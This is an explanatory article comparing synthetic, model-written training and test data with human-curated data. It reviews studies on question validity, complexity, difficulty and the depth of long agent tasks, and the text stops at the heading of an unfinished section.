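# Synthetic versus human-curated training and evaluation data: differences in complexity and their effect on measured model performance

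## What do "synthetic", "human-curated" and "complex" mean?

Language models are programs that learn to produce text and code from very large collections of examples. Developers also use examples to test the models after training. For a long time, people wrote these examples or collected them from existing sources. Since about 2022, it has become common for one language model to write examples for training or testing another, and these are called synthetic data. Human-curated data are examples that people wrote, or selected from real material and checked.

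If model-written test questions are simpler in structure than the problems skilled people write or face at work, a high score on them is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. Some of the confusion about whether they are simpler arises because researchers use "synthetic" and "complex" in several senses.

An example is synthetic if a model wrote its content (the question, task, code or dialogue). Human-written text with a model's label attached is not synthetic under this definition, but usage varies. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts, also counts the labels and scores that models produce. It adds that real and synthetic data lie on a spectrum, since human design shapes model-written data too.

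### How a test works

A benchmark is a test for language models, made up of items that each pair a question or task with a way to tell whether a response is right. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. In the simplest design, each item has a reference answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) paid for over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the article, so a grader can compare two strings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% still use exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

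String comparison breaks down for code, because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore attached an automatic check to each of the 164 programming problems in their HumanEval benchmark. The check consists of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted function on known inputs and inspect what comes back. A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers run many attempts and report a pass rate, the share that succeed. A related figure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n recorded attempts, c of them successful, the estimate for one item is

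pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random are all failures. An item that a model solves once in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@100 of 50%. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues were testing, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, which is why a score means little without its k.

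Test items for agents, which are models that act over many steps, need more parts. For command-line work, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses items that contain an instruction, a software environment, a reference solution and a verifier that inspects the state the agent leaves behind. The agent sees only the instruction and the environment. The reference solution is included to prove that the task can be done.

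The generator is the model that writes an item, and the solver is the model that tries to answer it. The same model may do both.

### Authorship, origin and checking

"Synthetic versus human" combines three questions: who wrote the item, whether the task comes from real work or was invented for the test, and who checked it. An invented task is artificial whether a person or a model invented it, but papers label such tasks inconsistently. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) calls ClassEval, a hand-written artificial test of programming, "synthetic", while *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) calls the same test "human-curated". Four cases show how the answers to the three questions can differ.

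| Case | Who wrote it | Real or invented | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written reading question | A model | Invented, about a real passage | Further model calls; a researcher, on a sample |
| Hand-written toy programming task | A person | Invented | Its writers, through unit tests |
| Real repository issue | A user or developer of the software | Real | Filtering rules and the project's own tests |
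| Model-written task with expert review | A model | Invented | People with the relevant skill |

The reading question comes from *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025). Gill, Ravichander and Marasović gave GPT-4 Turbo a Wikipedia passage, had it propose several questions, and kept the first one that passed a series of filters, each of which was another model call.

One toy task in HumanEval asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to problems from many existing collections. They wanted problems that were not in the training data and were not aiming for realism. Some of the problems resemble simple interview questions.

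For *SWE-bench* (2023), which uses repository issues, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 items. People wrote all of this material in the course of real work, but the researchers used rules to select it, so an item can be wholly human in origin and still have had no human reviewer. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 items that people validated by hand for clarity and solvability.

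*AutoCodeBench* (2025) comes close to the reviewed case. A model wrote the programming problems, and human annotators who could see another model's critique judged 87.6% of them accurate. The annotators assumed the problem statements were correct and checked only whether the test functions worked and matched the statements, so the figure doesn't account for flaws in the statements. Other datasets mix human and model work. *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024) describes BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 problems came from annotators working back and forth with GPT-4, and *AutoCodeBench* reports similar faults in BigCodeBench.

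People, as well as language models, invent test tasks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks include items their authors wrote by hand and 31.2% include items a language model generated. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% use constructed ones. A difference in scores between a "synthetic" test and a "real" one may therefore be due as much to the tasks being invented as to a model having written them. Separating the two effects requires a comparison that keeps the kind of task fixed and changes the writer.

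### Validity, complexity, difficulty and diversity

An item is valid if it follows its specification and has a correct, unambiguous answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that two experts, judging independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. It describes a typical failure in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check one particular folder, so a competent solver fails. Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" for the broader question of whether a test's score supports the claims people make with it. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without calculators, so its writers choose convenient numbers. Each question can be valid even if the total score reveals little about arithmetic with large numbers.

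An item's complexity depends on how many dependent steps it takes, how deeply its structures nest, and how many of its parts interact. Its difficulty is how often a given set of solvers fails it. The two often rise together, but difficulty can change while complexity stays the same. For example, the issues in SWE-bench Verified stayed equally complex over a year in which, by Anthropic's account, scores rose from 40% to over 80%.

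A high failure rate does not prove that a question is complex. Every solver can fail a one-step question about an obscure fact, or a question that is itself faulty. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely explanation is a fault in the task.

Diversity is a property of a whole set, and depends on how wide a range the items cover and how little they repeat one another. A set of a thousand intricate items has little diversity if they are all the same problem with the names changed.

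A reading question is more complex when answering it takes more semantic transformations, which are steps that change, combine or infer from the meaning of the source instead of copying its wording. Gill and colleagues discuss an example from CondaQA, a human-written test of reasoning about negation. In the passage, slightly reworded here, a fire destroyed nearly all of Parsons's possessions, with the exception of a guitar and an automobile. The question "What were the exceptions?" is valid but needs no transformation, because the solver can find the matching word and copy what follows it. Asking whether Parsons could use his guitar after the fire is also valid, but it needs two transformations. The passage doesn't mention using anything, so the solver has to work out that an exception to the destruction is a thing that survived, and then infer that the owner of a surviving guitar can still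 play it.

CondaQA also tests whether a solver took those steps. In an edited version of the passage, the guitar is among the destroyed possessions and only the automobile survives. Most of the words stay the same, but the right answer changes from yes to no, so a solver that relies on familiar wording will tend to get one of the two versions wrong. Replacing "with the exception of" with "apart from" preserves the meaning, so the answer should not change.

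Human-written questions are not necessarily of the harder sort. Gill and colleagues point out that a solver can answer many SQuAD questions by looking for a phrase of the right type near words related to the question.

Another reader might divide the reasoning in the guitar question into three steps instead of two. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) account for this by defining an example's complexity as its size under a fixed scheme of representation. They distinguish complexity from quality and diversity, a three-way division that later work often borrows. Quality is how correct and free of noise the data are with respect to a target task, which for a single item is close to validity. Diversity is how evenly a dataset covers the space of possible examples. They read the evidence as showing that quality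 mainly helps a trained model on tasks like those it trained on, diversity helps on unfamiliar tasks, and a suitable level of complexity helps on both.

Complexity has the weakest definition of the three terms in practice. The classical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the example. Researchers can rarely compute it, so they instead count things such as words, topic tags or nodes in a tree that represents an instruction's meaning. Havrilla and colleagues also informally describe complexity as "difficulty", and their list of complexity measures includes perplexity, which is how poorly a particular model predicts the text and therefore depends on the model as much as on the text.

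*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) notes that complexity is often equated with the relative concept of difficulty, which invites the question "difficult for whom and under what circumstances?" The paper illustrates quality, diversity and complexity with a request for pictures of a red cat. Quality concerns whether the picture contains a cat and whether the cat is red. Diversity concerns the range of breeds, settings and poses. A complex example might be a cat half hidden or lying in shadow. Even here, complexity is hard to separate from difficulty, since a cat in shadow seems complex largely because viewers struggle to make it out. If researchers measure complexity by failure rates, the claim that complex items are harder becomes true by definition, and the same dataset becomes "simpler" whenever a better model comes out.

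### Why developers generate data, and how the practice grew

In most accounts, the first reason for using synthetic data is cost. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that manual red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output, meant hiring security experts who spent up to 45 minutes on a single sample. Another said that dozens of teams in their organisation evaluated models every week, which was more than human reviewers could handle. Interviewees also valued control over the data's contents and freedom from privacy rules. One had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version.

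Leakage is another reason to generate test items synthetically. Once a test is public, its items can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. A generator can write replacements quickly, but tests built from human-written material can be renewed too. For example, Jimenez and colleagues can update SWE-bench with issues that users reported after a model's training ended.

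Before generators were good enough, large datasets such as SQuAD came from crowdsourcing, which means hiring many online workers for small tasks. The pay encouraged speed, and Gill and colleagues note that workers often reused the same patterns to finish faster.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and had it write more. A filter rejected new instructions that overlapped too much with the pool. GPT-3 then produced inputs and outputs for the new instructions. For classification tasks, the researchers had it generate the label before the input, because otherwise it tended to produce inputs that fit only one label. For a task about detecting grammatical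 errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.

One of the researchers inspected a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but the instruction, input and output were all sound in only 54% of cases. Training GPT-3 on the data nevertheless raised its score for word overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on a set of unseen language tasks, so a model can evidently learn from flawed examples. Errors matter more in a test, because a model that answers correctly loses marks when the reference answer is wrong. Gill and colleagues regard imperfect synthetic data as tolerable in training but unacceptable in a benchmark.

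Others soon adopted the recipe. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how Alpaca applied it with outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Evol-Instruct had a model rewrite existing instructions into harder ones. By 2025, according to *SWE-Factory*, a system called SWE-smith had produced over 50,000 programming tasks from 128 repositories, a hundred times the size of SWE-bench Verified. Some tests now use models both to generate data and to judge the answers, as *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) does.

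Checking of synthetic data has not kept pace with its generation. The most common method among Kapania and colleagues' interviewees was scrolling through the output to see whether it looked right, which several called "eyeballing". Pipelines for agent tasks are more systematic, but Huang and colleagues found that most verify only that a new task is solvable. Some also have the generator label each task's difficulty as it writes the task, but those labels correlate only weakly with how often models pass.

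## Are questions written by a model easier than questions written by people?

Questions written by a model were easier in most direct comparisons, although the size of the gap is uncertain and one kind of generated test was harder. Gill and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests, then gave the old and new versions to the same solvers. The tests were CondaQA, the negation test with the question about Parsons's guitar, and DROP, whose questions about quantities require steps such as counting or subtraction. GPT-4 Turbo used the same Wikipedia passages as the human writers and tried to follow the same rules, so the main difference between the versions was who wrote the questions.

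### Getting valid questions out of GPT-4 Turbo

The first prompts reused the instructions that the tests' creators had given to crowdworkers. One of the researchers read 16 questions from each promising prompt and judged what share followed the rules. The share was 18.7% with CondaQA's full instructions, 25% with only the part about questions, and 62.5% with DROP's instructions. Even the best result was well below the team's target of 85%, and the team began writing prompts from scratch.

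The new CondaQA prompt instructed the model to find what the passage negates, undo the negation, consider what the negation implies, and then write a question. The question had to target the negation, ask about an implication rather than a stated fact, have a permitted type of answer, and avoid restating the negation. This prompt alone reached 37.5%.

Generating eight questions for each passage and filtering them helped much more. Filters for the first three requirements raised validity to 68.7%, and adding one for the fourth raised it to 81.2%.

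For DROP, the largest gain in validity, from 43.8% to 75%, came from showing the model nine types of reasoning question and asking it to write one of each and rank them. A final filter removed questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport, after which all 16 questions in the sample were valid. On CondaQA, validity fell from 81.2% to 37.5% with a similar list of reasoning types.

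In samples of 100 or more questions, 72.8% of the questions generated for CondaQA and 88.7% of those generated for DROP were valid. Both figures are lower than the best results on 16 questions, as usually happens when researchers pick the prompt that did best on a small sample. Some of the invalid questions were answerable. For example, one DROP passage states that China launched four invasions of Burma between 1765 and 1769, and GPT-4 Turbo asked how many invasions China launched in those years. The solver only has to copy the number, but DROP requires questions to take some reasoning.

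### Testing a question against edited passages

Both tests also use contrast sets, groups of nearly identical items with different right answers, like the two versions of the guitar passage. Another CondaQA passage is about a college song, composed by a former president of Reed College, that people rarely hear today. The question asks whether the composer's estate would now earn noticeable royalties from it if he had copyrighted it, and the right answer is no.

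CondaQA's human writers then edited the passage in three ways. A paraphrase edit calls the song "seldom heard", which doesn't change the answer. A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, so that the song is popular now but was rarely heard in the composer's time. An affirmative edit removes the negation, so that the college still uses the song. The answer should become yes after either the scope or the affirmative edit.

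The question and its four passages form a bundle, and full-bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which a solver gets all four answers right. A solver that always answers no would be right on half the passages about the song but get no credit for the bundle. Even a solver that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the bundles. On CondaQA's development set, people answered 91.9% of the original items correctly and completed 81.6% of the bundles, while OpenAI's o3-mini answered 72.4% of the items correctly and completed 45.9% of the bundles. Narrower scores pair the original passage with only one kind of edit.

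DROP's contrast sets include compositional edits, which add a reasoning step. In one example, the original question is how much more a Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The edited question is how much more one sold for in 2016 than the 2007 and 2008 sales combined.

DROP's main score is token F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the solver's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the solver produced, then

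F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference answer is "Roddy White" and the solver writes "wide receiver Roddy White". Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Numerical answers get either full credit or none. For consistency, an answer counts as correct if its F1 exceeds 0.8.

GPT-4 Turbo had to write the edits as well as the questions. It produced paraphrases and affirmative edits fairly reliably from the first prompts, but scope edits took several more rounds. In the method that worked, the model wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, changed the sentence so that the answer changed, and then fitted the new sentence back into the passage.

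### Sixteen researchers compare the versions

Before scoring any solvers, Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers to compare human-written and model-generated questions and edits side by side, in random order. The researchers imagined they were creating the test, chose the item that better met the specification, and marked any that were invalid.

Judges rated 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The judges preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human-written one in 32.3%, and they called the rest ties. For DROP, they preferred the generated question in 25% of pairs and the human-written one in 18.8%.

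Gill and colleagues describe this as a frequent preference for generated material, but the study was small. The percentages correspond to 31 pairs of CondaQA questions and 32 pairs of DROP questions, so the differences in validity amount to two CondaQA questions and one DROP question. For compositional edits to DROP questions, the researchers preferred the human versions, by 34.4% to 18.8%. It is safer to conclude that experts saw little difference in quality between the two sources.

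The study also casts some doubt on the validity rates above, which rest on one researcher's judgement. That researcher accepted 77.4% of the generated CondaQA questions in this sample, while the outside judges accepted 64.5%. The outside judges were strict with human work too. The original crowdworkers had interpreted the rules in slightly different ways and sometimes added flourishes, and these departures stood out beside a generated question that followed the rules exactly.

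### How the solvers scored

Valid questions can still be ambiguous, so Gill and colleagues paid 59 people to answer the generated questions and kept a question only when two out of three people agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744. This filter left 66 DROP questions, 59 CondaQA questions on the original passages, and 44 complete CondaQA bundles. The researchers then ran seven solvers five times on each version of each test and averaged the runs.

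All seven models did significantly better on the generated version of DROP. The F1 of o3-mini, for example, was 75.2 on the human version and 92.7 on the generated one.

Results on CondaQA were less uniform. Five of the seven solvers scored higher on the generated version by every measure, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed significantly more full bundles on the human version. Both had trouble with the generated affirmative edits, and the researchers found no pattern in the logs to explain this.

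An earlier version of the paper gives detailed CondaQA results for five solvers, from a variant of the experiment that used a separate chat for each passage-question pair. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Accuracy, human | Accuracy, generated | Full bundles, human | Full bundles, generated | Affirmative pairs, human | Affirmative pairs, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.8 | 79.7 | 27.9 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 42.3 |
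| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 81.4 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | 67.8 | 81.4 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 81.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 55.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.1 | 83.1 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 32.6 | 30.6 |

Models may score higher on generated tests because of self-bias, the extra score a model gets on a test it generated itself. Self-bias can't be the whole explanation here, because o3-mini and Qwen gained more accuracy on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than GPT-4 Turbo did.

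Sampling error is a bigger concern. With 59 questions, each counts for 1.7 points of accuracy. Qwen's gain amounts to ten questions, GPT-4o's to three, and Llama's loss to one. If we treat the two sets of questions as independent samples, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 8 points, and only Qwen's gain is more than twice that. Running each test five times, as in the main experiment, reduces the noise from variation in a solver's output, but not the sampling error from having so few questions.

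The generated CondaQA questions look simpler on average, and they are shorter, at 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. One passage describes Sigma Octantis, a star that is barely visible on a clear night and lies more than one degree from the south celestial pole. The human-written question was whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree, which depends on both the star's faintness and its position. The question GPT-4 Turbo generated was whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. A solver could answer that without reading the passage, because clouds hide any star.

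Other pairs are nearly equivalent. A passage on manatees states that adults lack incisors, canines and premolars. The human writer asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, and GPT-4 Turbo asked the same about a canine tooth.

### How much of the gap is due to the writer?

DROP shows the larger and more consistent gap, but its comparison is also the least fair. DROP includes only human-written questions that BiDAF, a reading model from 2017, failed to answer. Gill and colleagues did not filter the generated questions this way because they were wary of the side effects of building a test against a particular model. Some of o3-mini's 17.5-point gap could therefore be due to the removal of questions that were easier for BiDAF, and not to human authorship. Applying the same filter to the generated questions would show how much.

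The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. It consisted of questions for which other researchers had later written compositional edits. On the full set of DROP questions from which the contrast set was built, o3-mini scored 84.3, about nine points higher than on the sample. Its score of 92.7 on the generated version is only about eight points higher than that, which is about half the original gap.

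It isn't clear which comparison is better. The larger gap is fair if the passages in the sample were hard, since that would have made the generated questions harder too, but not if the editors had picked out hard questions. The researchers ruled out one explanation for the sample's difficulty, its many numerical answers, which get no partial credit. Such answers were even more common among the generated questions, at 96.6% against 77%.

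In both tests, the generated questions went through a validity check and then a check that people agreed on the answer, while the human-written questions kept the answers from the original datasets. If some of those answers were wrong or debatable, they would lower scores on the human version without making its questions more complex. But both original tests were public years before the experiment, so leakage into training data may have raised scores on the human version and hidden part of the gap.

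CondaQA is the cleaner test of whether authorship affects difficulty, because Gill and colleagues mention no filter like BiDAF for it. The evidence for a gap is weaker there. Most solvers scored higher on the generated version, but the differences were too small to measure well with a few dozen questions.

The result also comes from one generator, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, used in one particular way. The team refined its prompts for validity, never for difficulty, and notes that splitting question writing into small steps with a check on each may have made the questions easier. Refining for difficulty would have required collecting human answers and testing solvers again after every change to the prompt.

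### Expert-written and generated laboratory tasks

A more recent comparison, with newer solvers and much longer tasks, found a large gap. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test from real measurements in condensed-matter physics. Experimental physicists contributed 37 tasks. In each, an agent operates virtual instruments that replay recorded data, then must interpret the results. In one task, the agent must compare the field maps from two magnetic-field sensors to estimate the distance between the sensors in three dimensions.

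The researchers built an automated pipeline to see whether they could produce such tasks more cheaply. People chose physics papers with accompanying datasets. A language model summarised each paper's goal, methods and claims and selected a scientific question. It then picked one slice of the data that could support the question, stated what that slice could and couldn't show, and wrote the task, the reference answer and the grading rubric. An expert reviewed the results only at the end. This produced 47 tasks, which the researchers call semi-synthetic because the data and papers are real.

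A model graded every attempt on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means partial credit with significant gaps and 3 means mostly correct. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the mean score was 1.88 on the expert-curated tasks and 3.07 on the semi-synthetic ones. The difference of 1.19 points is far larger than each combination's standard error on the expert-curated set, which was mostly between 0.10 and 0.14.

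Cai and colleagues think the generated tasks were easier because they had a narrower scope for analysis and required fewer judgements that build on one another. This is plausible, because agents working on the expert-curated tasks met 70–83% of the grading criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysis. A task with less analysis therefore contains less of what agents do worst. Building each generated task on a single slice of data, as the pipeline does, would also tend to keep the analysis narrow. But the researchers did not count the steps in either set. They inferred that the generated tasks were less complex from the fact that they were easier, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

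This comparison is less controlled than the one on reading tests. The two sets use different experiments, which may not be equally hard to analyse. Experts checked the rubrics for the curated tasks throughout, but the generated tasks had generated rubrics that an expert saw only in the final review. If those rubrics were less demanding, work of the same quality would get higher marks on the generated tasks.

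Memory may also have helped the solvers more on the generated tasks, which all came from papers, whereas 17 of the 37 expert-curated tasks used no public dataset. Some of the 1.19-point gap could therefore come from easier marking or familiar results. But the gap is wide enough that an organisation replacing expert tasks with this pipeline's tasks would get a very different impression of how well agents do laboratory work.

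### Easier knowledge questions, harder arithmetic

An older study, *DataGen* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found that model-written questions were sometimes easier and sometimes harder than human-written ones. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote new versions of four well-known tests: GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) and HellaSwag (common sense). The models worked from a description of each test and a few sample items, and wrote new items instead of rewording old ones. The researchers did not use their framework's optional step for making items harder.

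Seven solvers took the original tests and the new ones. The table gives their average scores in percent. The two groups of solvers differ slightly because neither generator took its own test.

| Test | Original | GPT-4 version | Original | Claude 3 Opus version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.6 | 81.1 | 64.4 | 77.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.7 | 84.1 | 56.8 | 74.1 |
| HellaSwag | 72.4 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
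| GSM8K | 71.6 | 61.0 | 71.6 | 35.7 |

GPT-4's version of MMLU was easier than the original for all seven solvers, and Claude's was easier for six of the seven. Both generated versions of TruthfulQA were easier for every solver. On generated HellaSwag questions, the average score was higher, but several solvers did worse. The generated MMLU and TruthfulQA questions were about as long as the originals, so a generated question can be easier without being shorter.

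These averages need some caution because the paper gives two different scores for ChatGPT on the original TruthfulQA, 82.5% in the comparison with GPT-4's version and 43.2% in the comparison with Claude's.

On GSM8K, six of the seven solvers did worse on GPT-4's version than on the original, and all seven did worse on Claude's. Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest that models had overfitted to the original GSM8K, so that their scores on it overstated their ability to reason. Overfitting would make the original look easier than it is, even if the new problems were no more complex.

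Wrong reference answers could also explain much of the drop. When the researchers examined GPT-4's generated mathematics problems, only 44% of the answers it had supplied were correct. They then had the model write a short program to solve each problem and replaced its first answer wherever the two disagreed, which raised the share to 88% (the paper's main text gives 92%). If a share q of the reference answers is right, and a solver would get a share a of the problems right with a perfect answer key, its expected score is roughly

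score ≈ q × a.

If GPT-4's problems were exactly as hard as the originals, a would be 71.6%. If q were also 88%, the expected average would be 63.0%, close to the 61.0% the solvers achieved. On these assumptions, faulty answers account for about four-fifths of the drop.

The results on Claude's version fit the same pattern. Every solver, weak or strong, scored between 46% and 54% of its score on the original. Harder problems would normally reduce weak solvers' scores by a larger proportion than strong solvers' scores, whereas an answer key that was about half wrong would cut every score by about half. The 88% figure covers only GPT-4's problems, so this explanation for Claude's version is inferred from the scores.

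Faulty answers are a less likely explanation for the gains on MMLU and TruthfulQA, since they normally lower scores. They could raise scores only if the solvers gave the same wrong answers as the generator.

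## Do long tasks written by a model require many dependent steps?

Long tasks written by a model usually don't require many dependent steps, as far as researchers have been able to measure, but neither do most human-curated tasks. Cai and colleagues suspected that their generated laboratory tasks needed fewer judgements that build on one another, but they did not count the steps. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026), Huang and colleagues found a way to estimate the number of dependent steps in command-line tasks.

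An agent does these tasks in turns. In each turn, it writes one or more commands, the software around it runs them, and the agent reads the output before its next turn. Developers want long tasks for testing and training because an agent that handles short tasks may still lose track of what it has learned, or make an early mistake that spoils the later steps. Long tasks are expensive for people to write, and generators have now produced tens of thousands. The usual evidence that a generated task is long is that a model took many turns to complete it.

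### Work and depth

An instruction might list sixty new employees and ask the agent to create an account for each. This takes sixty commands, but none depends on the output of another, so the agent can put them all in one script and finish in one turn.

Suppose a database will not start. The agent tries to start it and gets an error that names a log file. It opens the log, which traces the failure to a configuration file. It opens that file and finds an unfamiliar setting, looks up which values the installed version accepts, and changes the setting. The task needs only five commands, but it takes five turns because the agent must read the output of each command before it can write the next.

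Huang and colleagues borrow the terms "work" and "depth" from parallel computing to describe this difference. Work is the number of operations a task needs, and depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence. The accounts task has more work, while the database task has more depth.

A dependency between two steps adds depth only when the agent could not have planned for the earlier step's output, because only then does the later step need its own turn. If one command prints a file name that the next command needs, a script can pass the name along without the agent reading it. A script can also contain branches, such as one set of commands for version 2 of a program and another for version 3.

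Formally, the depth of a task is

D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e),

where π is a strategy for choosing commands, e is a possible starting state of the computer, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ only in details that the instruction leaves open, such as file contents and software versions. Depth is therefore the number of turns that the best strategy needs in the worst case. The work is

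W* = min over a of |a|,

where a is any sequence of commands that completes the task from its actual starting state, and |a| is its length in lines. This definition assumes that the agent already knows the starting state, so looking around and recovering from errors add to depth but not to work.

### Measuring depth with a turn limit

Nobody can try every strategy in every state, so Huang and colleagues estimate both quantities. For work, they count the lines of the reference solution, leaving out blank lines and comments. For depth, they use turn-capped evaluation. They tell the agent that it has at most T turns, stop it after turn T, and grade whatever it has done by then. The estimated depth is

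D = the smallest T at which a model completes the task,

with T taken from the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80.

It matters that the agent knows its limit, because without one many models explore and work in small steps by default. The notice about the limit includes advice to batch commands and skip unnecessary steps.

The researchers measured depth with two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek first tried each task twice with no stated limit. If it failed both times, the researchers counted the task as unsolved and gave it no depth estimate. Otherwise, the models had up to two attempts each at the lower limits, and the researchers kept the lower of the two models' results.

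The method works only if the models combine commands when they have to. This was tested on specially built tasks. Some had ten independent steps. Others had ten steps that each needed the previous answer, but the agent could read all the steps in a file from the start, so one script could work through the chain. With a limit of three turns, the two measuring models succeeded in all 12 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which tends to handle steps one or two turns at a time, failed every run. In a control task, each step was encrypted with the answer to the previous one, and no model finished the six steps within three turns.

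The estimate will still be too low if a model guesses the computer's state correctly, because the definition requires a strategy that works in every possible state. It can be too high if a model fails by bad luck or spends turns waiting. The agent software waits at most 60 seconds for a command in each turn, so a ten-minute build can use about ten turns without the agent having to decide anything. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. Adding GLM cut the number of existing tasks with a depth of at least 5 from 40 to 29, and a third model might cut it further.

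### The audit of six datasets

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from four synthetic datasets and two human-curated ones. The synthetic datasets represent quite different ways of generating tasks:

- For TMax, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, had a model write tasks from random combinations of features such as subject, skills and number of commands.
- For SETA, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, had a model turn material from sites such as Stack Overflow into tasks, then make some of them harder or easier.
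- For FACET, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, had a model combine published instructions for agents into larger scenarios.
- For RST, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, had a model extend existing tasks again and again over fifteen rounds.

The human-curated datasets are Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified. People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Chu, Hu and colleagues (*TerminalWorld*, 2026) built TerminalWorld-Verified from recordings of developers' terminal sessions and reviewed its 200 tasks by hand.

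The last four columns of the table cover only solved tasks. The turn counts come from DeepSeek's shortest successful run without a stated limit.

| Dataset | Sampled | Solved | Median depth | Depth of 5 or more | Median turns | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 1 | 0% | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 2 | 8% | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 1 | 2% | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 2 | 21% | 7 | 119 |
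| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 1 | 11% | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 1 | 10% | 9 | 11 |

The models could complete 278 of the 296 solved synthetic tasks (94%) within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten solved tasks had a depth of 1, meaning that a model wrote every command before seeing any output. This took more reasoning. On tasks with a depth of 1, the models wrote about twice as much text under a one-turn limit as without one, although they issued about the same number of commands.

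The synthetic tasks did involve more work, with a median of 68 lines compared with 17 for the human-curated tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that generation methods have mostly added work rather than depth.

One family of RST tasks shows how a generator adds work. The original task asks the agent to run a comparison tool on two pairs of files and save the results in three formats, and its solution is 10 lines long. The first round moves the list of comparisons into a configuration file and asks for a validation report, which lengthens the solution to 66 lines. By the fifth round, the agent must also repair faults in the configuration file, and the solution is 219 lines long. By the fifteenth, the agent must also repair the input files, write a diagnosis and pass a set of tests, and the solution is 347 lines long. The goal is still to produce correct comparison reports. Some added steps,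 such as diagnosing the faulty configuration, could require the agent to read before acting, and RST has the largest share of deep tasks among the synthetic datasets. Even so, 79% of its solved tasks took three turns or fewer.

### Why turn counts mislead

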